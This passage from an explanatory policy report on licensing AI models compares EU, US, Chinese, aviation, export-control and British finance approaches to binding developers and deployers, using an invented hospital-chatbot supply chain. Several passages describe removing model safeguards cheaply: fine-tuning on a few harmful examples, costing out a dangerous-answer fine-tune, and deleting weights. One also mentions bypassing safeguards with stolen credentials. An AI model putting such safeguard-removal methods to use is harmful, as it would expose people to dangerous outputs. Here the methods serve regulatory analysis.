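A licence for the developer as an organisation is riskier, because Aldwick could qualify with one model and release a much more capable one 11 months later. The authority could limit such a licence to models with no more than twice the time horizon of the one it tested. At the current pace of doubling, Aldwick would need a new assessment about every 3.6 months. Five developers would together need about 17 assessments a year, which a well-staffed authority could handle if each took a month. If each took six months, the authority would have about eight under way at any time.

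*Certified Safe* argues that licences for models need no regular renewal because the frontier moves so quickly, and proposes periodic tests and inspections instead. This makes some sense for a model that its developer will soon replace, but Eastmere might use the same chatbot for years. An expiry date would require the developer to show that the model is still safe enough, rather than leaving the authority to find the time to reopen an old decision.

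Renewal would also need new tests. In January, METR had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and a test that every model passes is little help in comparing their capabilities. If the authority needed 210 days to change its official tests, as ordinary American rulemaking can require, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in the meantime.

If the authority is slow to decide on a renewal, the licence could expire and Eastmere could lose its chatbot even though nobody had found anything wrong with it. In the United States, a nuclear power plant that applies for renewal at least five years before its licence expires can keep operating until the regulator decides. Five years would be far too long for AI, but a developer that applied two months early could get the same protection, provided that the authority could still suspend the model in an emergency.

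## Duties that the law places directly on deployers

A developer's licence binds only the developer, so it places no duties on a hospital that uses the model. Lawmakers can instead write duties for the hospital into the statute. The hospital then owes those duties whatever its contract says, and a public authority can enforce them even if the developer would rather not upset a customer.

### How aviation divides the work

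American aviation law puts separate duties on aircraft makers, airlines and the workshops that modify aircraft. The FAA approves an aircraft's design by giving its maker a type certificate. An airline needs its own certificate to operate, and must show that it has suitable managers, training, manuals and maintenance to get one. A workshop that wants to make a major change to the design, such as turning a passenger plane into a freighter, needs a supplemental type certificate.

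Information has to move both ways. The maker must supply maintenance instructions, and airlines must report certain failures to the FAA.

If the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same type may share, it issues an airworthiness directive. Anyone who flies an affected aircraft without complying breaks the law, and each flight is a separate violation. A manufacturer's service bulletin is usually only advice unless a directive makes it compulsory.

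A directive that reaches every operator quickly can still fail if the regulator has misunderstood the fault. In November 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an emergency directive gave operators three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals, but a second crash followed four months later.

Under a similar system for AI, Aldwick, the invented developer, would receive approval for its model. Tarnside would need approval for any major change to the model, and Eastmere Hospital would need a certificate to use the model on patients. If the model started giving dangerous advice about blood thinners, a directive could require every hospital to switch off that function within three days.

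Copying the whole system would be impractical, because far more organisations use AI than run airlines, and most of their uses are harmless. Regulators also know who owns each aircraft, whereas nobody has a list of everyone using a particular version of a model. Requiring certificates only for dangerous uses would make more sense. Directives would matter more for open-weight models, which each user has to update, than for models that run on the developer's computers, which the developer can repair for everyone at once.

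### What EU developers must tell the firms that build on their models

The EU's AI Act contains parts of this arrangement but does not require deployers to hold a certificate. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to firms that build the models into their own products. The information must be enough for those firms to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, integration instructions, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

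Aldwick therefore owes this information to Tarnside but not to Eastmere, which has to rely on what Tarnside passes on. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that a firm like Tarnside will use the developer's documents to assess the risks of its own product, and then write new documents for its customers. Information missing from Aldwick's documents can therefore easily be missing from Tarnside's too.

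Brown (2023) argues in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that deployers also need a way to report problems back to whichever supplier is best placed to fix them.

### What the hospital itself must do

Article 26 puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. It is already law but will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Suppose Tarnside's chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside check, which makes it high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Eastmere would have to:

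- use the chatbot according to Tarnside's instructions
- put people in charge of overseeing it who have the competence, training and authority to do so
- make sure that any data it feeds in, such as discharge notes, is relevant and representative
- monitor how the chatbot performs
- keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months

If Eastmere has reason to think that using the chatbot as instructed endangers patients, it must stop using it and promptly tell Tarnside and the national authority. For example, a nurse might notice that the chatbot is telling patients on blood thinners that heavy bleeding is normal. If a patient has already suffered serious harm, Eastmere must report the incident immediately, to Tarnside first.

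The duty to stop could work faster than an airworthiness directive because the hospital doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. But the hospital must notice the problem and be willing to switch off a useful service. A hospital that monitors badly will also have less reason to suspect a danger.

Good evidence would help an authority check a deployer's oversight of its AI system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies think an organisational chart is enough. It recommends naming a reviewer, defining when that person should intervene, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

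A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

None of these duties requires Eastmere to get permission before deploying the chatbot. The closest thing to a licence requirement is a registration rule for public authorities, which may not use certain high-risk systems that are missing from an EU database.

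Several authorities could supervise the same chatbot. The AI Office supervises Aldwick's model, while a national authority supervises Tarnside's product and Eastmere's use of it. If Aldwick sold its own hospital chatbot, the AI Office would generally supervise that too, under amendments that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes. The national authority would still supervise Eastmere's use of the chatbot.

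### How a deployer can become a provider

The Act puts much heavier duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it. These include managing the system's risks, writing technical documents and getting the system through the required assessment. Under Article 25, which also does not yet apply, Eastmere could take on these duties in three ways.

**Rebranding.** Eastmere sells Tarnside's chatbot to other clinics as "Eastmere Nurse". Eastmere becomes the provider because it has put its name on a high-risk system already on the market. According to the wording on activeMind.legal's *Article 25* page, becoming the provider does not override a contract that allocates the duties differently.

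Eastmere alters the chatbot so that it recommends doses of painkillers, a use that Tarnside's assessment did not cover. If the change is a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk, Eastmere becomes the provider.

Eastmere buys a general office assistant and repurposes it to rank applicants for nursing jobs. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, this turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. On a natural reading of the law, Eastmere could do this just by writing a prompt.

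Repurposing matters most for general-purpose AI, because one product can do many jobs. It is fair to hold an organisation responsible for a risky use it chooses, but a hospital's personnel department is poorly equipped to assess a language model.

The amended text on EUR-Lex requires the original provider to give the new provider enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A seller of office software could easily add that sentence to its terms, leaving Eastmere with a provider's duties and little information.

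Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 may also limit a seller's ability to exclude high-risk uses through its terms of service. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a seller cannot rely on those terms if its examples or general marketing promote such uses. If the office assistant's adverts showed a manager ranking job applicants, the seller would probably have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

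Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching this duty and added AI models to the list of supplies, so the duty now clearly covers Aldwick's dealings with Tarnside.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says that supply chains are often more complex than the roles defined in the Act. Tarnside's chatbot might also use one company's search tool and another's translation service, and a wrong answer could come from any of them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted that in June the AI Office was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification.

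### Which dates moved

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay gives businesses more time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
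|---|---|---|
| Information for firms building on a model (Article 53) | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Articles 25 and 26, for listed uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Most transparency duties (Article 50) | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendments also softened a duty that already applied to deployers. Deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Eastmere's direct duties under the Act are therefore fairly light as of December 2026.

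Older systems get a further exemption. If Tarnside first sells its chatbot in June 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Other copies of the same version are also exempt, so a private hospital could buy one in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Replacing the underlying model with a newer one would probably count as a significant change, so most AI products will lose the exemption fairly soon. But the exemption gives Tarnside a reason to keep an outdated model in a medical product.

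### The one-third test

Article 25 covers finished systems. The Act does not specify when someone who retrains a general-purpose *model* becomes the provider of a new one, with duties under Article 53. The Commission therefore proposed a test in guidelines published in July 2025.

A modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains, the Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change. The new provider's duties cover only its modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the new provider must also notify the Commission and manage those risks.

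If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the developer used, the guidelines instead use a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk and 10^23 if it does not.

The table uses Aldwick's model, which took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and the same chip speed and rental price as the earlier cost estimates.

| Original model | Training compute | Modifier's threshold | Cost of reaching it |
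|---|---|---|---|
| Aldwick's | Known | 1.3 × 10^26 | $185 million |
| Aldwick's | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.6 million |
| A model without systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |

If Aldwick keeps its figure secret, the threshold at which its customers become providers is 40 times lower. A firm that used 10^25 operations to modify the model would then be a provider, but it would be well below the threshold if Aldwick published the figure. Aldwick's secrecy therefore creates work for its customers, who cannot make it disclose the figure except by negotiating for it.

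Tarnside is nowhere near either line. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (or weight) and each token (a word or part of a word). If Aldwick's model has 200 billion parameters and Tarnside trains it on 50 million tokens of nursing advice, the total is:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 6 × 10^19 operations

That would cost about $83 in computing. The threshold for the amount of computing is about two million times higher if Aldwick's figure is known, and more than 50,000 times higher if not. Tarnside would remain the provider of its chatbot, which is a system, but would not become the provider of a model.

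This seems right for nursing advice, but removing a model's safeguards can be even cheaper. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Afterwards the model followed almost any harmful instruction. They also found that training on harmless data could accidentally weaken safeguards, so Tarnside's nursing data might weaken them too.

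Suppose someone trains a copy of Aldwick's model on 500,000 tokens of answers to dangerous requests. This takes 6 × 10^17 operations, about one 200-millionth of the threshold, and costs less than a dollar. The modified model could be far more dangerous than the original, but the person who made it would be much less likely to count as a provider than someone who spent $200 million improving the original's Portuguese.

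The compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk. It should say so explicitly, because a modifier reading the guidelines would naturally look at the threshold first. Hacker and colleagues' approach would cover this case more directly, because it is based on whether the change significantly alters the risk.

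The guidelines also do not specify whether the compute used in repeated modifications is added together. Three rounds of 5 × 10^25 operations would each fall below Aldwick's known threshold but together exceed it. Orrick sensibly advises modifiers to keep a running total.

Below the threshold, the guidelines imply that the original developer remains responsible unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the developer what it changed. Aldwick could therefore be responsible for documenting changes it does not know about, unless its contract requires Tarnside to disclose them.

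### China's filing and registration

In China, companies need official clearance before they launch many generative AI services. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers such a service to the public in mainland China and the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures also cover companies that provide the service through someone else's model, but not tools that an organisation uses only internally.

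A technical standard issued in 2024 sets unusually precise pass marks. A company must test the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The limit on unnecessary refusals stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. A company that builds on another firm's model must choose one that has already been filed.

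The authorities have a lighter procedure for products that directly call a filed model, for example through an API. The company registers the product with the local internet regulator and shows users the model's name and filing number. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Companies registered another 105 products under the lighter procedure in 2024.

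If Eastmere were in China and Tarnside only connected its chatbot to a filed model, registration would probably be enough. But Tarnside's extra training on nursing advice would probably require a full filing, because the chatbot would no longer be calling the filed model directly. The same $83 of training is millions of times too small to matter under the EU's test. China's approach is better at catching cheap but dangerous changes, but it also puts many harmless ones through a full assessment.

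China's "filing" requirement seems to work as a licence, despite its name. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, writes that Chinese regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its alignment with "core socialist values". Loesel was arguing against pre-release reviews of models in the United States, so had a reason to stress the dangers. Still, the political content of the tests is a real drawback, because regulators who can block a dangerous chatbot can also block one that criticises the government.

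### How common are deployer duties?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison of jurisdictions outside the United States and China. It covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. The 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills it examines contain 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, prohibiting particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

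Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 43 apply to deployers and 40 to providers. But only three provisions on risk assessment apply to deployers. Governments apparently expect a hospital to test the chatbot it uses, but rarely expect it to consider what would happen if the same model failed in every hospital at once. This is reasonable, because a single hospital cannot see the wider risk.

Only 22% of these 382 provisions are in binding law, and only six of the 136 on evaluation are. Deployers also usually do their own assessments. Schwab and colleagues report in their abstract that no country outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they identify such a duty in South Korea's 2025 framework law.

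The study gives no total for deployer duties. Its counts also leave out defence and most laws that are not specifically about general-purpose AI, including the ordinary medical and data-protection rules that bind a hospital.

Guidance can have more force than its legal status suggests when the deployer already holds a licence. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance that calls for yearly cybersecurity reviews of outside AI suppliers. The guidance is not law, but according to an expert reviewer, a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. This is close to the aviation model, where the regulator has power over the airline as well as the aircraft. A health regulator that licenses hospitals could similarly add conditions on AI, often without a new AI law.

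This approach reaches only organisations that already need a licence, and it tends to rely on reporting rules written for other problems. An AI failure at a bank might go unreported if it caused no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample. If a nurse at Eastmere corrected the chatbot's advice about bleeding before a patient followed it, the other hospitals using the same chatbot might never hear about it. American airlines, by contrast, must report many equipment failures even when nobody is hurt.

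## Duties passed on by contract and licence terms

Lawmakers can bind deployers such as hospitals without writing duties for each of them into a statute. A licensing authority can require a developer, as a condition of its licence, to impose the duties on its customers by contract. Lawyers call a condition that passes down a chain of contracts a flow-down term. The authority then has to supervise only a few developers, and a developer can cut off a customer much faster than a regulator can prosecute one.

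### Following one condition to the hospital

Suppose the AI Commissioner in the invented licensing law licenses Aldwick's model on the condition that nobody uses it to advise patients on treatment unless a qualified clinician first approves each answer. Aldwick sells API access to Hollin, an invented cloud reseller. Hollin resells it to Tarnside, which sells its chatbot to Eastmere Hospital. Every contract repeats the condition.

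| Agreement | Who can enforce the condition | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Commissioner's licence to Aldwick | The Commissioner | Fine Aldwick, or suspend or revoke the licence |
| Aldwick's API contract with Hollin | Aldwick | Cut off Hollin or sue it |
| Hollin's contract with Tarnside | Hollin | Cut off Tarnside or sue it |
| Tarnside's contract with Eastmere | Tarnside | Switch off the chatbot or sue Eastmere |

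Eastmere's chatbot gives 2,000 answers a day. At a minute each, checking them takes nurses 33 hours a day, and one busy winter the hospital stops checking. The Commissioner has no direct claim against Eastmere, Tarnside or Hollin, because none of them holds the licence or has a contract with the Commissioner. Aldwick has no contract with Eastmere either, so it has to press Hollin, which has to press Tarnside. Tarnside must then decide whether to cut off a paying customer. Aldwick could instead block all of Tarnside's traffic, but every other hospital using the chatbot would lose it too.

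Lawsuits do little to enforce these duties because courts usually award damages only for the claimant's own loss, and Tarnside loses nothing when Eastmere skips the checks. A patient who got bad advice about bleeding could sue Eastmere for negligence, but normally couldn't enforce a contract they weren't party to.

The licence could close part of this gap by requiring every contract in the chain to give the Commissioner a right to enforce the condition. English law has allowed contracts to give third parties such rights since 1999. Enforcing such a right against a customer abroad would be harder.

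The condition can also weaken as it passes down the chain. Aldwick's contract might require "review by a qualified professional", Hollin's "appropriate human oversight", and Tarnside's only that a nurse be available. Eastmere could then comply with its contract and still defeat the purpose of the licence. The obvious remedy is to require each company to copy the condition word for word.

Companies at the top of a chain may not look very hard for breaches further down. Brown gives an example from electronics, where manufacturers impose codes of conduct on their suppliers. In 2021 Brazilian police found that companies had been extracting illegal gold from indigenous land since 2015, and some of it may have ended up in phones and games consoles. Apple said it had removed more than 150 smelters and refiners from its supply chain since 2009. Removing a supplier is a real penalty, but it comes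 after someone has discovered the problem, as the police did in this case.

### California's flow-down term

California has already put a flow-down term into law. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to embed a hidden, machine-readable label in AI-generated images, video and audio. Under the original text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, a developer that licensed its system to another company had to bind that company by contract to keep the labelling working. If the developer learned that the company had disabled the labelling, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the company then had to stop using the system.

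The penalties fell mainly on the developer, which risked $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, state and local lawyers could also seek an injunction against a customer, but only if it kept using the system after the developer had revoked its licence. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

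These rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and lasted less than two months. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, replaced them with a procedure that Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes:

1. The developer tells each customer about its duties under the Act.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable customer has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the customer's access or send a notice.
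3. A customer that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back to the developer.
4. If the customer doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

This is an improvement, because the developer no longer has to punish its own customer and the state learns of the breach within about a week. But the developer has to act only on what it knows, and the law does not require it to monitor or investigate customers, so a developer that never looks will rarely have anything to report. For a condition like human review, which leaves no trace in the model, the law would also need to require spot checks. Aldwick could ask a random sample of hospitals each month for records of who approved which answers.

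Flow-down terms also depend on careful drafting. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a commentary on the August draft, found that the bill moved the customer's duty to a different subdivision, but the enforcement clause still referred to the old one. Such a mistake could leave the state unable to enforce the duty.

### Export licences

American export controls have a more developed version of this system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which restricted Anthropic's models in June, often sets licence conditions that concern the foreign buyer, such as a ban on military use. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the exporter must send those conditions in writing to each party they bind and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. The exporter is responsible for the licence's terms, except those directed at someone else.

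This exception makes the buyer answerable for the licence conditions that apply to it. If a foreign company breaks them, BIS can penalise it or cut it off from American goods, even though the exporter holds the licence. A foreign company with no assets in the United States may ignore a fine, but losing access to American technology can seriously harm its business.

A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* give the standard wording on every licence, which makes the applicant responsible for informing the other parties. BIS adds that a buyer may not resell the goods unless the application asked for permission. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day it was issued.

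Under a similar rule, Aldwick would name Hollin, Tarnside and Eastmere in its application, describe the chatbot and send each of them the human-review condition. Eastmere would sign to confirm that it had received the condition. If the hospital stopped checking the chatbot's answers, the Commissioner could act against it directly and show that it had known about the duty.

Aldwick would face an enormous amount of paperwork if it had to name every customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, which is a long time for a hospital to wait for permission to switch chatbot suppliers. Aldwick's licence could instead approve ordinary customers as a class and require names only for dangerous uses, such as access to a version with fewer safeguards against hacking.

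Export controls also can't guarantee that buyers obey, but an inspector can visit a factory and count machines. Eastmere's signature proves only that the hospital received the condition, so an inspector would have to watch its staff or trust its records to learn whether a nurse read each answer.

### Appointed representatives in British finance

British financial law places responsibility on the firm at the top of the chain. A firm normally needs authorisation to sell investments or insurance, but the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 exempts a firm that becomes the "appointed representative" of an authorised firm, known as its principal. The principal must accept responsibility in writing for an agreed part of the representative's business. It is then responsible for the representative's actions in that part of the business as if it had expressly permitted them.

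The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), can therefore sanction a principal that fails to control its representative, and a customer who receives bad advice can claim against the principal. Since December 2022, principals have had to notify the FCA 30 days before an appointment takes effect, review each representative every year, and report on the representative's revenue and complaints.

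The FCA tightened the rules because many principals supervised their representatives badly. In 2021 it found that principals generated 50% to 400% more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of business principals do, but some had made a business of renting out their authorisation, which gave them a reason to sign up many representatives without supervising any of them closely. The Treasury announced in 2025 that it would require firms to get specific permission to act as principals.

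Two Court of Appeal decisions show that a principal can limit which business it is responsible for, but can't avoid responsibility for that business by instructing its representative how to do it. In *Anderson v Sense Network* (2019), investors lost money in a fraudulent scheme run by a representative. The court held that the principal was not liable, because running the scheme was not part of the business it had accepted responsibility for. In a 2024 case, the principal, Kession Capital, had told its representative to deal only with professional clients. The representative sold to ordinary investors anyway, and the court held Kession responsible.

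This distinction would be useful for AI. If Aldwick accepted responsibility for Tarnside's medical chatbot, the requirement for human review would be an instruction about how to provide the service. Aldwick would be accountable to the Commissioner and to injured patients, even though its contract required Tarnside to insist on review. It would have to check Tarnside's competence before supplying it, visit or audit it every year, and stop supplying it if problems continued.

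The cost depends on how many customers the rule covers. If Aldwick had 50,000 business customers and each annual review took two working days, it would need about 450 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only 500 medical customers would take about five. The rule should therefore apply only to dangerous uses. Even then, Aldwick might refuse small firms like Tarnside, because one bad customer could cost Aldwick more than that customer pays in fees. AI law could address this by copying the British system, which lets a representative apply for its own authorisation.

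Which design is better depends on the condition. The export model, which holds each party to its own conditions, suits human review because Eastmere decides whether nurses check the answers. If the danger lies in the AI model itself or in Tarnside's retraining, the hospital can do little about it, so it is fairer to hold Aldwick responsible. Brown similarly warns that smaller firms supplying customers directly may lack the power or access to manage every risk.

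### What developers already require

The main developers already impose rules like the human-review condition, though no law requires them to. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Anthropic's policy from the same autumn requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it reaches members of the public. Google's policy forbids automated healthcare decisions that seriously affect people's rights unless a human supervises.

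A developer can change such a policy at any time or make an exception for a large customer. A licence condition would remove that freedom. It would also protect a developer that wanted to keep its rules when a powerful customer pressed it to drop them. The Pentagon, for example, had a dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Developers have several ways to enforce their terms:

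- **Customer checks.** In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some models through its API. Anthropic barred companies with majority ownership from countries it does not serve, including China. These checks establish who the customer is, but not what its own customers do.
- **Monitoring.** Automated filters look for banned uses in requests and answers, and OpenAI normally keeps API records for up to 30 days for this purpose. Hospitals often negotiate for the developer to keep no records, to protect patients' privacy. This removes much of the evidence for later checks, in one of the fields where human review matters most.
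- **Cutting off access.** The developer can close an account within minutes, without going to court. Anthropic did this to OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid using its models to build competing ones.

The last example involved a commercial rival, and developers have a financial reason to enforce that kind of term. They have less reason to check whether a paying hospital employs enough nurses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models did not refuse requests for medical, legal or financial advice even where the developer's terms restricted it. This is partly unavoidable, because the model cannot tell whether a doctor will read the answer, but it means that developers rely mostly on the written policy to restrict such use.

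Henderson and Lemley also knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. That same month, Microsoft sued a group for using stolen credentials to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI models that Microsoft hosted, but the suit relied heavily on anti-hacking laws. A regulator should therefore not assume that contract terms would survive a serious legal challenge.

### Two different things called a licence

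Tarnside's private licence from Aldwick is only a promise not to object to certain uses, unlike the public licence that Aldwick gets from the Commissioner. Aldwick can choose to forgive Tarnside for breaking the private licence, but nobody in the private sector can forgive Aldwick for releasing a model without the public licence.

A company may hold a developer's licence without a public licence, or the reverse. Someone who downloads a model under a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache-2.0 has the developer's consent to use it commercially, but that consent doesn't make it lawful to deploy the model as an unapproved medical device. A public licence would give Tarnside no right to use a model whose owner objected.

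Henderson and Lemley quote a 2024 report in which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration raised the possibility of a government agency reviewing and approving a model's private licence before the developer publishes the weights. The agency could then insist on a clause requiring human review, but its approval would not give the developer any new way to enforce that clause.

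### Open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the developer can cut off access. Once Aldwick publishes a model's weights, Tarnside can run a copy on its own computers. Aldwick can't switch that copy off, so it can rely only on the terms of the licence.

Responsible-AI licences (RAILs) allow people to use and modify a model but prohibit uses such as discrimination and disinformation, and require anyone who passes the model on to keep the same prohibitions. Meta's Llama licences are similar, with an acceptable-use policy and some commercial terms. The Llama 2 licence banned using the model's outputs to improve most other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped that ban but required derivative models to put "Llama" at the start of their names.

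*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found RAILs on 24% of the models with a licence on Hugging Face in January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found them on 12.1% of models and open-source licences on 61.5%. The 24% and 12.1% figures may not use the same base, so they are weak evidence of a decline, but most developers who share models don't restrict their use.

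The restrictions may also be unenforceable. A copyright licence works because copying without permission is illegal, so the user has to accept the owner's conditions. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are probably not protected by American copyright, because they are functional numbers produced by a training process. If they are right, a person who copies the weights needs no permission and has no reason to accept the conditions.

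Aldwick could then rely only on contract law, which binds the people who agreed to the terms. Suppose Tarnside downloads the model, accepts the human-review condition and gives a copy to another firm without mentioning the condition. Aldwick might sue Tarnside, but the other firm never agreed to the terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

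The answer may be different in Europe. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) agrees that copyright is hard to claim because weights lack a human author, but suggests that the EU's separate database right could protect them, since it rewards investment instead of creativity. European developers would then have a claim against strangers who copied the weights, if courts accepted that the weights form a database.

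Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly. They welcome the prospect that some terms may be unenforceable, particularly those that suppress competition or discourage honest research, and they object to companies creating rights for themselves by posting a web page. Their argument is convincing for the ban on building competitors, but losing safety terms would be more serious, at least until a statute replaces them.

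### How licence terms disappear

Even enforceable terms don't work if the next user never sees them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study collected information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, up to April 2025. It then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for software that used any of 9,112 popular models, and found 136,375 projects that ran a model instead of just mentioning it.

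The project's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, usually because a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Licences written specifically for AI, such as RAILs and Llama-style terms, accounted for most of these cases. Only 0.4% of the projects using models with such licences kept a licence of that kind.

The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on the method. It fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's table of compatible licences. They point out that this older table was made for ordinary software and does not account for restrictions on use. But the 35.5% figure probably overstates legal breaches. A programmer can put an MIT licence on her own code while the model keeps its original terms, and code that only fetches a model from Hugging Face may not pass on a copy of it.

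Regulators still face the same practical problem, because someone who reads the MIT licence will reasonably think that any use is allowed and may never learn that the terms of the model inside forbid unreviewed medical advice. The problem also seems to grow as people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models, found that licences tend to become more permissive as one model is built from another.

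Many of these mistakes would be easy to correct. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggested a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. A site like GitHub could run such a check automatically when someone uploads code.

Required licence texts and notices also go missing under permissive licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a later audit by largely the same team, found that 95.8% of the models labelled permissive lacked the licence text they were supposed to include, and that only 5.75% of applications preserved a proper notice from the model, according to Yuskeselieva (2026) in *Beyond the source code*. If developers fail to pass on a short notice that costs them nothing, a condition that requires hiring nurses is unlikely to be passed on more reliably.

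### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, to more than a million daily users. It did not mention that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, an outside developer found the connection in data that Cursor's API returned. A Cursor co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed it.

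Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence that requires large commercial users to credit the model. Cursor had obtained the model through Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access. Moonshot called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership", and the companies seem to have settled the matter between themselves, so nobody outside them knows whether Cursor broke the licence.

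Yuskeselieva's main point is that the way a model is delivered affects whether its users see the licence. A programmer who downloads a model usually gets a folder that could contain the licence. One who rents it from a host like Fireworks gets only the model's outputs and has to look up the model's page to find any conditions. End users may not know which model they are using.

This case concerned only credit for the model. But suppose Kimi K2.5's licence had required human review of medical advice and Tarnside had used the model through a host. Eastmere could have learned of the condition only from Tarnside, and Moonshot might not have known that Eastmere existed.

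A licensing authority could require hosts to display the model's name and conditions to every business customer, and require those customers to do the same. It could also check whether they comply. Yuskeselieva describes a method by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena that tests whether one model derives from another and needs only API access. In tests covering more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct. This is accurate enough to decide whom to investigate, but not to fine anyone without further evidence.

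### Should an authority allow open release?

The case for restricting open release is that a developer can't recall or repair published weights if it later finds a danger. Users can also remove the built-in safeguards, and Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3% of a model's weights was enough to do so. The people most likely to remove safeguards are the least likely to obey an acceptable-use policy.

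The case for open models is that most users are not dangerous and benefit greatly from them. Eastmere could run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' records would never leave the building and no supplier could withdraw the service. Researchers can examine the model without asking its developer for access. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how open models could help poorer countries, such as by supporting health and education services in local languages. Officials of the Asian Development Bank, which funded the study, warn in a foreword that requiring complete openness could invite misuse. Another foreword points out that a free model is of little use to people without the computers and expertise to run it.

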